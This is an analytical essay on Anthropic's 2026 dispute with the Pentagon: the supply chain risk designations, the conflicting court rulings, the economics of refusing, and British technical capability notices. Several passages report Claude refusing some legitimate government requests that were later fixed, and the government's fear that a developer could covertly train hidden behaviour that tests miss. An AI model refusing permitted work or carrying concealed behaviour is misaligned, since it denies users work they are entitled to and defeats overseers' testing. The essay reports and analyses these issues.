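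The Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator had no part in the dispute, but they obeyed at once and either stopped using Claude or began phasing it out. The formal letter Hegseth signed on 3 March was narrower than his post, covering only procurement for national security systems. Amodei said the law allowed no more than this, according to Thubron in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also took the narrower view and kept offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

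### Talks, a war and Mythos

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, had been negotiating with Amodei by email since December. On 2 March he wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the words "I think we are very close here."

The talks still failed. That day the news site The Information published an internal message in which Amodei accused the Department and OpenAI of lying about their own agreement. He also wrote that Pentagon officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not praised Trump. Amodei apologised, according to Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article based on Reuters reporting. Thubron writes that a person familiar with the talks told reporters that public insults from Trump and his officials were also partly to blame for the failure.

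Meanwhile, the military used Claude in its war against Iran. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which helps officers identify targets. Michael admitted that removing Claude would be difficult: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It briefed officials before releasing the model and gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it at about that time. The National Security Agency is part of the Department that had declared Anthropic a risk. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's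 *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

These dealings suggest that few officials expected Anthropic to sabotage its models. Agencies may also have disagreed, since the people who defend government networks had less reason to care about the clause than Hegseth did. In either case, officials were more willing to work with Anthropic when it had something they could not easily get elsewhere.

By mid-June the Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. Michael still called the company a supply chain risk in September, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, and he repeated the claim on television in November.

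### The Department's reasons

The Department's written justification for the designation is Michael's four-page memo, which he finished three days after the public announcements. He wrote that the risk grew as the negotiations went on. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions, conducted the dispute through the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

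Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. For the company, this was an offer to relax its rules in an emergency, but for a commander it could mean phoning a private company while missiles are in the air. Both descriptions are fair, because somebody has to grant the exceptions to any ban that allows them. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

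Less evidence supports the complaint about an operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented to one of the Department's software vendors about Claude's use in the operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The government's evidence does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, thought it wrong, or wondered whether Claude could do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection, and Michael did not claim that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

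The Department's supporters make a better argument when they point to the military's dependence on its vendors. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a vendor whose product is essential to military missions creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Soldiers train with their equipment and plan around it, so they need to know beforehand what it will do. A Pentagon official quoted by Thubron said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

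Michael told CNBC in March that the problem went beyond the contract, because Anthropic had a different policy preference "baked into the model". He was referring to the company's constitution, which describes the values it trains Claude to have. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix it, and nobody accused the company of malice. A military unit in combat could not wait for such a fix, but careful testing or a different supplier would address that danger without a ban on Claude at the housing regulator.

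In November Michael said that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two the company had defended in the negotiations. He may have meant Anthropic's older policy, since the company had offered to drop most of the other restrictions under an agreement the two sides never reached.

### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

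Anthropic gives a finished model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and the Department and the cloud companies test it before approving it for use. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department also tests.

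The two limits were therefore only promises in a contract. If officials had used Claude to search the private messages of millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out from a leak, as the public did with the NSA's call records. It could then have sued or refused to supply the next model. The promises still had some value, because a Pentagon lawyer could cite them to stop a plan, and officials who broke them would risk a lawsuit if the violation leaked.

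These facts refuted the most alarming claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's moral views. That is possible in principle, since tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But any developer could do the same, including one that had accepted every term the Department wanted.

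Other developers that refuse a military use will face the same difficulty. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and cut them off, but this gives it the kind of power over operations that Hegseth objected to. If it instead provides a copy for the military's own network, the Department has less reason to fear the company's interference, but the company has to trust the Department to follow the restrictions.

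### What other developers accepted

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to provide its models for classified work.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said the contract still excluded mass domestic surveillance and did not let its models direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. These exclusions added little to the rules that already bound the Department. After criticism, OpenAI announced within days that it had added a sentence ruling out intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved. By its own account, OpenAI accepted weaker wording than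 Anthropic but kept more technical control. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in his leaked message, though he had reason to be biased because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems a few days before the deadline, and announced no comparable limits. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. According to press accounts, the agreement described mass domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as uses for which the system was not intended, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with further suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI published only excerpts of its contract and the other companies disclosed less, so outsiders cannot tell how much the remaining limits would restrain anyone.

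Some employees of these companies sided with Anthropic. Before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the same two uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Thirty-eight people working in AI also filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, arguing that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how people might misuse the technology.

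Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its separate appeals court case, lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting "in their personal capacities", among its supporters. It adds that nobody had yet filed in support of the government. That means little, because the government had not yet filed its own brief, and outside groups normally file after the side they support.

The employees did not persuade their companies to refuse. Their protests may have helped change OpenAI's wording, which is less than Google's employees won in 2018, when management gave up the Maven contract.

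### The price of refusing

The contract itself was a very small part of Anthropic's revenue. It was worth a maximum of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts the company's *run rate* (recent revenue projected over a full year) at about $14 billion in February 2026, so $100 million was about 0.7 per cent of its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, government agencies account for less than 1 per cent of annual revenue.

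Hegseth's wider ban put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic's executives estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026, and even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"* reports that Lockheed Martin was among the contractors distancing themselves from the company.

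Anthropic made its estimate while asking a court for urgent help, so it had a reason to make the damage look large. Its run rate rose to $47 billion by late May, but a judge had blocked the government's actions on 26 March, so this growth is weak evidence of what the ban would have done.

If the government had enforced Hegseth's post literally, it could have destroyed Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, each owned at least 10 per cent of the company and provided much of the computing power it needed. A ban on "any commercial activity" would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Trump's orders against law firms put the same pressure on the firms' clients, but law firms, unlike Anthropic, can work without data centres.

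### When one supplier refuses and another agrees

Suppose five developers could each meet a government's demand, and each would independently refuse with probability 0.8. The probability that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the government has about a 67 per cent chance of getting what it wants from at least one of them, even though each would probably refuse.

The table gives the probability that at least one developer complies.

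| Number of developers | Each refuses with probability 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |

Real companies do not decide independently. If all five always acted together, the government would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. In a less extreme case, the public might be angry half the time, and every company would then refuse. In calmer periods, each would refuse independently with probability 0.6. Each company would still refuse 80 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one complied would be 46 per cent, down from 67 per cent if they always decided independently.

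Competition has the opposite effect, because each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies. If exactly one of the five always accepted, and each was equally likely to be the one, each company would again refuse 80 per cent of the time, but the government would always find a supplier. A developer's probability of refusing is therefore not enough to predict whether the government will succeed.

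AI developers have reasons to act together. Hegseth made the same demand of all of them in his January order, and they recruit from the same small group of researchers, many of whom have friends at the other companies. They also have financial ties. After Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, Amazon was due to own about 14.7 per cent of it and Google about 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic's Models 'Great Products,' Jassy Says 'We're Big Believers'*. But Google also sells a competing model, so it can benefit when Anthropic loses a customer, even though it has a stake in Anthropic's success. In February competition outweighed the reasons to act together, and OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the ban.

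An 80 per cent chance that any one developer would refuse now looks high. Only one of the four companies with July 2025 agreements refused the clause outright. If each had independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of one refusal or none would have been below 3 per cent. If the chance were instead 25 per cent, matching the one refusal in four, at least one of five developers would almost certainly comply. But four companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI and Google reportedly kept at least some wording about the disputed uses.

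Replacing a supplier also takes time. More than three months after the ban, the Department had not moved all its AI work off Claude. Anthropic therefore delayed the change but did not prevent it. A delay of a few months could matter if an official wanted AI for an unlawful purpose before an election or a court ruling. The delay would matter less if the military already had several suppliers, as the Department now intends.

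### Whether Anthropic would refuse again

Anthropic's decision is good evidence that some managers will risk serious losses over a principle. Amodei knew about the threats and had three days to give in. He could have signed the clause and relied on the Department's assurance that it did not want the forbidden uses, but he chose to be excluded.

He also had advantages that another chief executive might lack. The contract was small, the founders' control of the company protected him from impatient shareholders, and many consumers approved. The Hans India reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart after the ban.

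Anthropic's conduct in February does not show whether it would resist harder demands, such as a statutory order that carried prison terms or a demand to hand over its weights. It refused to sign a contract term, but it did not try to withdraw Claude from the war in Iran, and it had accepted the model's use in offensive cyber operations. When the Commerce Department restricted its newest models in June, Anthropic complied within hours.

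Anthropic's incentives have changed since February because the government now has even less influence over it as a customer. Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) report in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* that the company's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October. At that level, the 2025 contract would bring in about 0.1 per cent of revenue. No single customer provides more than 10 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

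But Anthropic has become more dependent on investors and on the companies that supply its computers. Ghaffary and Forgash report that it has commitments of nearly $901 billion, mostly for computing power and chips, with about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company also expects to pay Musk's SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available. Musk says either side can end that arrangement. His companies also develop a model that the Pentagon can buy instead of Claude, so he could gain from a new dispute in which Anthropic lost computing capacity as well as the Pentagon's business.

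Officials can now also put pressure on Anthropic through its share price. The company sold shares to the public at $83 in November, and they ended their first day of trading at $97.17. The next morning Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, and the shares were trading at about $87 before the market opened. They had already fallen from the previous day's high of $115.10, so nobody can say how much of the drop he caused. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them, which gives it a new reason to avoid public attacks by officials.

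Employees could push Anthropic either to resist the government or to give in. Those who can now sell their shares can more easily afford to resign on principle, but those who still hold a lot of stock would lose money in another dispute.

Anthropic was still fighting the designation when it published its prospectus in October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the appeals court had upheld one version of the designation in September by two votes to one, a month after Judge Lin struck down another, and that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if the company wins.

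## What the courts decided in the Anthropic cases

Anthropic won one case and lost another because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws on the same day, 3 March 2026. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A challenge to a designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code goes to a federal trial court, and Anthropic sued in northern California. A challenge under section 4713 of title 41 goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California it also challenged Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company and Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude.

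### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed section 3252 in 2011. The military was buying more of its computer technology from a global industry, and Congress feared that an enemy could tamper with the technology. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any federal agency can use it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
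| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that an agency buys, and the data in it |
| Steps required | Consultation with procurement officials; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs; notice to the company and 30 days to reply; similar written findings; notice to Congress |
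| Exception for urgency | None for these steps | The agency can act first and give notice later |
| Effect | Excludes the supplier from contracts for national security systems | Excludes the supplier from the agency's purchases and from its contractors' work on them |

Neither law lets an official forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the supplier.

Hegseth used the urgency exception, so Anthropic had no chance to reply before the exclusion began. It received notice on 4 March but, according to its opening brief (Anthropic 2026), did not get the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

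### Temporary relief in one court only

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation, and took effect on 2 April after a seven-day pause. The Department of War could still stop using Claude by any lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

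In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The court did not consider who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because the company could not later recover its losses from the government. But it described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

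The two orders were consistent, because only Lin had considered the merits. But the April order is discouraging for any developer that refuses a demand in wartime, because it allowed the exclusion to continue without anyone having decided whether the exclusion was legal.

### Lin's ruling on retaliation

On 27 August Lin decided Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the main facts. The 59-page order gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for.

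To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but it argued that Anthropic had merely been negotiating a contract, not engaging in protected speech. Lin replied that limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation.

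There was plenty of evidence of officials' motives. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, but Lin found no sign that anyone in the Department had called the company a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

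The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Dario Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract term. Lin answered that newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, so public criticism came before the threat too. She also noted that the government's lawyers now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. That inference is weaker, because the lawyers' position during the lawsuit is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

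The breadth of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. If the military had only wanted a different supplier, the government's personnel office would have had no need to block Claude.

For the same reason, Lin refused to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as a customer. No ordinary customer could order other companies to boycott a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

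### Lin's ruling on due process

Damage to a company's reputation violates the Fifth Amendment only if the company also loses something to which it has a legal right. Lin held that Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal contracts on the same terms as everyone else. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

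A warning would have let Anthropic correct the mistaken claim in Michael's memo that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. The government offered no evidence that the matter was too urgent for a warning. It also could not plausibly cite secrecy, since it had filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

### Lin's ruling on administrative law

The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order for military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that the order therefore had no legal effect and that Lin should not take it literally. But Hegseth had announced that it took effect immediately and had never withdrawn it, and several law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin treated it as a real order and struck it down.

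On the designation, Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary, however stubborn it is. The government argued that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely, but it had no specific reason to suspect the company of planning any. Lin wrote that if distrust alone were enough, the limits Congress placed on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

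The Department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees lacked the explanation the law requires. The Department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

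Lin also found that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael finished his memo justifying the designation one business day after his superior, Hegseth, had publicly ordered it. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future versions.

A separate claim concerned the other agencies and relied on the rule that agencies may not impose sanctions without legal authority. Lin ruled against the Department and eight other agencies that had ended their use of Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department. She ruled in favour of five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record showed that they had taken only interim steps.

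### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued, as the steel companies had in 1952, that the president had no power to give the order. Lin rejected this claim. She held that the company, which had cited four procurement laws only in passing, had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

Losing this claim made little difference to Anthropic, because its other claims were enough to block the order. The loss might matter more to a future developer. If a president told every agency to stop using a model, cited cost as the reason, and said nothing about the developer's opinions, the developer would have no obvious retaliation claim. It would need to find a specific procurement law that the order broke.

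### What Lin ordered

Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and made the injunction permanent. As Lee and colleagues point out, she refused the government even a short pause. She noted that the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm to national security.

The injunction binds the agencies but not Trump personally, and it does not require anyone to buy Claude. The Department may choose another supplier if it does so lawfully and is not punishing Anthropic for its speech.

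### Why the D.C. Circuit ignored motive

The D.C. Circuit had two petitions from Anthropic when it ruled. It joined the second to the first after the company received the Department's decision on a request for reconsideration in early June. Fifteen outside groups had filed briefs supporting Anthropic on 22 April, including 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, and Catholic theologians. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one outside brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

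At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Department's distrust of its supplier might be enough reason to exclude Claude. On 25 September they ruled for the government, in an opinion by Katsas. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

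Anthropic had argued that section 4713, like section 3252, covers only people who mean harm. It said that because the law refers to sabotage and to acting "maliciously", a company that openly trains its model to decline certain tasks should fall outside it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority disagreed, holding that the word "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

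The majority could therefore accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and still rule against Anthropic. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 refers to any person. Congress wrote section 4713 seven years later and chose broader words, which is a good reason not to give the two laws the same meaning.

### Why built-in limits counted as a risk

The majority then concluded that Anthropic was manipulating the product, within the meaning of the law, by training Claude to refuse some tasks. It reasoned that training shapes the model's design and that a refusal denies the user a function. Katsas described this manipulation as a certainty rather than a risk, because Anthropic does it deliberately and says so.

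The court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk even though the company had no access to installed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, says the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

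Lin had looked at much the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion. The Department can decline to install a new version of Claude, so it largely controls the danger from updates. But it cannot remove the limits already in the current model without retraining it, and Anthropic's good intentions don't help an officer who needs the missing function.

The majority concluded that the Department had "ample support" for its decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also accepted Hegseth's findings that the matter was urgent and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The finding of urgency is hard to reconcile with his decision to keep Claude in service for up to six months. Even if the military needed that time to replace Claude, it also had time to hear Anthropic's objections.

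### The constitutional claims in Washington

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's speech and due process claims. The majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

The same Constitution applies in both courts, so the two statutes do not explain this difference. Part of the explanation may be that the courts were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which looked like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which looks more like a customer's choice. Section 4713 also lets an agency act before giving notice in an urgent case, so Anthropic's due process claim was harder to win in the D.C. Circuit once the court had accepted that the case was urgent.

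These differences do not entirely remove the conflict. Lin found that retaliation motivated both the wider bans and the section 3252 designation. Hegseth made the section 4713 determination on the same day as that designation, and the Department drew its reasons largely from the same memo by Michael. If Hegseth was punishing Anthropic's speech with one, it is hard to see how he had a different motive for the other.

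### The dissent and the case for a narrower reading

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented from two other Republican appointees, both named by Trump. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with Katsas, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

There is a good argument for a narrower definition. Judges often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Here, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, the introduction of malicious functions and the extraction of data, all things a supplier might do without the customer's knowledge. If the phrase also covered ordinary design, the specific terms would hardly be necessary.

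On the majority's reading, a truck maker that fits a speed limiter has manipulated the truck's design because it has deliberately denied the driver a function, even if the limiter is disclosed on the first page of the brochure. It would be more natural to say that the truck has a limited top speed and that a buyer who needs to go faster should choose another. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can measure a truck's top speed but cannot list in advance everything Claude will refuse.

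The majority's argument about motive is therefore more persuasive than its argument about manipulation. A well-meaning engineer can introduce a dangerous hidden function, and Congress could sensibly have wanted agencies to exclude the product. It is less clear that Congress wanted to treat a limit as a threat to the supply chain when the supplier has disclosed it and the customer has accepted it in a contract.

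### What remains in force and for whom

The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems. Its contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to check for indirect uses too, such as a subcontractor's software that runs on Claude, before signing any certificate of compliance.

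Outside the Department's work, Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic. Contractors can use Claude for their other customers, and civilian agencies may not carry out Trump's ban. The 2018 Act permits orders that exclude a supplier from several agencies at once, but *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported in the spring that the government had issued none against Anthropic. Officials could still try to issue one, but they would have to explain why the company's limits on weapons and surveillance endangered civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture.

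The victory in California matters more to Anthropic's revenue than the defeat in Washington, because Hegseth's boycott put far more of its sales at risk than the loss of military work did. But the defeat matters more in the dispute over military use, because it left the Department with a valid designation, and the Department needs only one to exclude Claude.

The courts also moved at very different speeds:

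- **The wider bans and the section 3252 designation.** Lin's first injunction took effect 34 days after Trump's announcement. Her final ruling came 181 days after it.
- **The section 4713 designation.** The D.C. Circuit ruled 205 days after Anthropic received notice, and the company had no relief at any point.

The Department had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which ended in early September. A win for the company in Washington on 25 September would have come about three weeks after that deadline. Anthropic could then have competed for new contracts, but officers would already have learned to use other models, and no judge could have ordered them to switch back.

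### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed smaller panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they leave out the panel rulings that the full court let stand. Appeals courts rarely grant requests for rehearing by the full court, but several features of this case make it more likely, including a divided panel, a new reading of a statute, and a trial judge elsewhere who found retaliation on much the same evidence.

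A rehearing would not by itself end Claude's exclusion. The D.C. Circuit normally sets aside a panel's judgment when it agrees to rehear a case, but the Department's order, which excludes Claude, would stay in force until the court suspended or cancelled it. Whoever lost the rehearing could ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The California ruling could also change. The government had 60 days to appeal Lin's final judgment, and the National Law Review article on the designation reported no further action in the weeks after the Washington decision. If the Ninth Circuit hears the case, it can consider the D.C. Circuit opinion that found no constitutional violation, but it does not have to follow that opinion.

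### What the rulings mean for built-in limits

Under Lin's ruling, a developer does not become a supply chain risk under section 3252 by openly telling the military what its model will not do. The Department can refuse to buy the model, but it can designate the developer only if it has a specific reason to suspect covert tampering. It may not use the designation to punish public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a developer much less protection. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, almost every developer manipulates its models, including those that accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. An agency would still have to find that the risk is significant and that exclusion is necessary for national security. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on such questions, so in practice a developer's protection may depend on officials choosing not to designate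 it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening the definition and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable.

The ruling may also discourage the limits that work best. A developer can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, or run separate software that blocks forbidden requests. The contract is the weakest, since the developer has to trust the military to keep its promise. But a contract alone doesn't change the product's design, so the developer could argue that it has manipulated nothing. The majority's reasoning applies much more closely to trained refusals and blocking software. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to give the military an unrestricted model and rely on its promises.

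That advice might not be enough either. Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were themselves only contract terms. The majority pointed to Claude's training, but a later court could read the opinion to cover any restriction that keeps the military from a function it considers necessary.

A designation under section 4713 lets the government stop using a model, but it doesn't let the government force the developer to change the model. Anthropic has kept its two limits and can afford to, because the Department was never a large customer. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the military would have to choose between its limits and most of its income.

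## Compulsion and protection in other countries

British ministers can secretly order a technology company to change its product. Some powers held by Britain and other governments go further than any Congress has clearly given an American president. The features of these powers that matter most to an AI developer are what the state can compel, whether it can keep the order secret, who reviews the order, and what the owner gets back.

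### British notices and Apple's backups

Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a communications company a *technical capability notice*, which obliges it to build and maintain the means to help with future surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* requires the home secretary to first consult the company, consider the cost and feasibility, and get approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. Neither the company nor its staff may reveal the notice without permission. The government must pay part of the cost of compliance, but it doesn't have to compensate the company for customers who leave.

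A company can ask the home secretary to review a notice and need not comply until the review ends. During the review, however, it may not change its service in any way that would make it less able to help the authorities. Lavabit's owner shut his company down after handing over its keys, but a British company might not be allowed to shut down during a review.

Apple received a notice in January 2025. In February it stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups so that even Apple cannot read them. In March it went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal agreed to proceed on assumed facts so that it could discuss the notice without confirming that it existed. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on those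 assumed facts, the notice's obligations covered iCloud users worldwide.

The government tried to keep even the existence of the lawsuit secret. It did not want the hearing to appear in the daily case list, according to the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In April 2025 the tribunal overruled the government and named the parties.

Diplomatic pressure helped Apple sooner than the lawsuit did. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have exposed Americans' data. The Home Office issued a new notice in September, which reportedly left out American users. Apple's first claim lapsed because circumstances had changed, and it filed a second in July 2026. In *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt*, Henrys quotes a government spokesperson who said police need access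 to some communications to protect the public from terrorism, serious crime and child sexual abuse. But criminals and foreign spies could also attack a system that can open backups for the police.

For almost two years the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 the information regulator accepted this response to a freedom of information request, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records. On 19 November the tribunal rejected it. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the judges saw no harm to national security in confirming the notice. They inferred that the government had itself authorised officials to brief the press, and it had let Apple brief members of the US administration. (Two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that Apple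 could talk to the vice president but not to them.)

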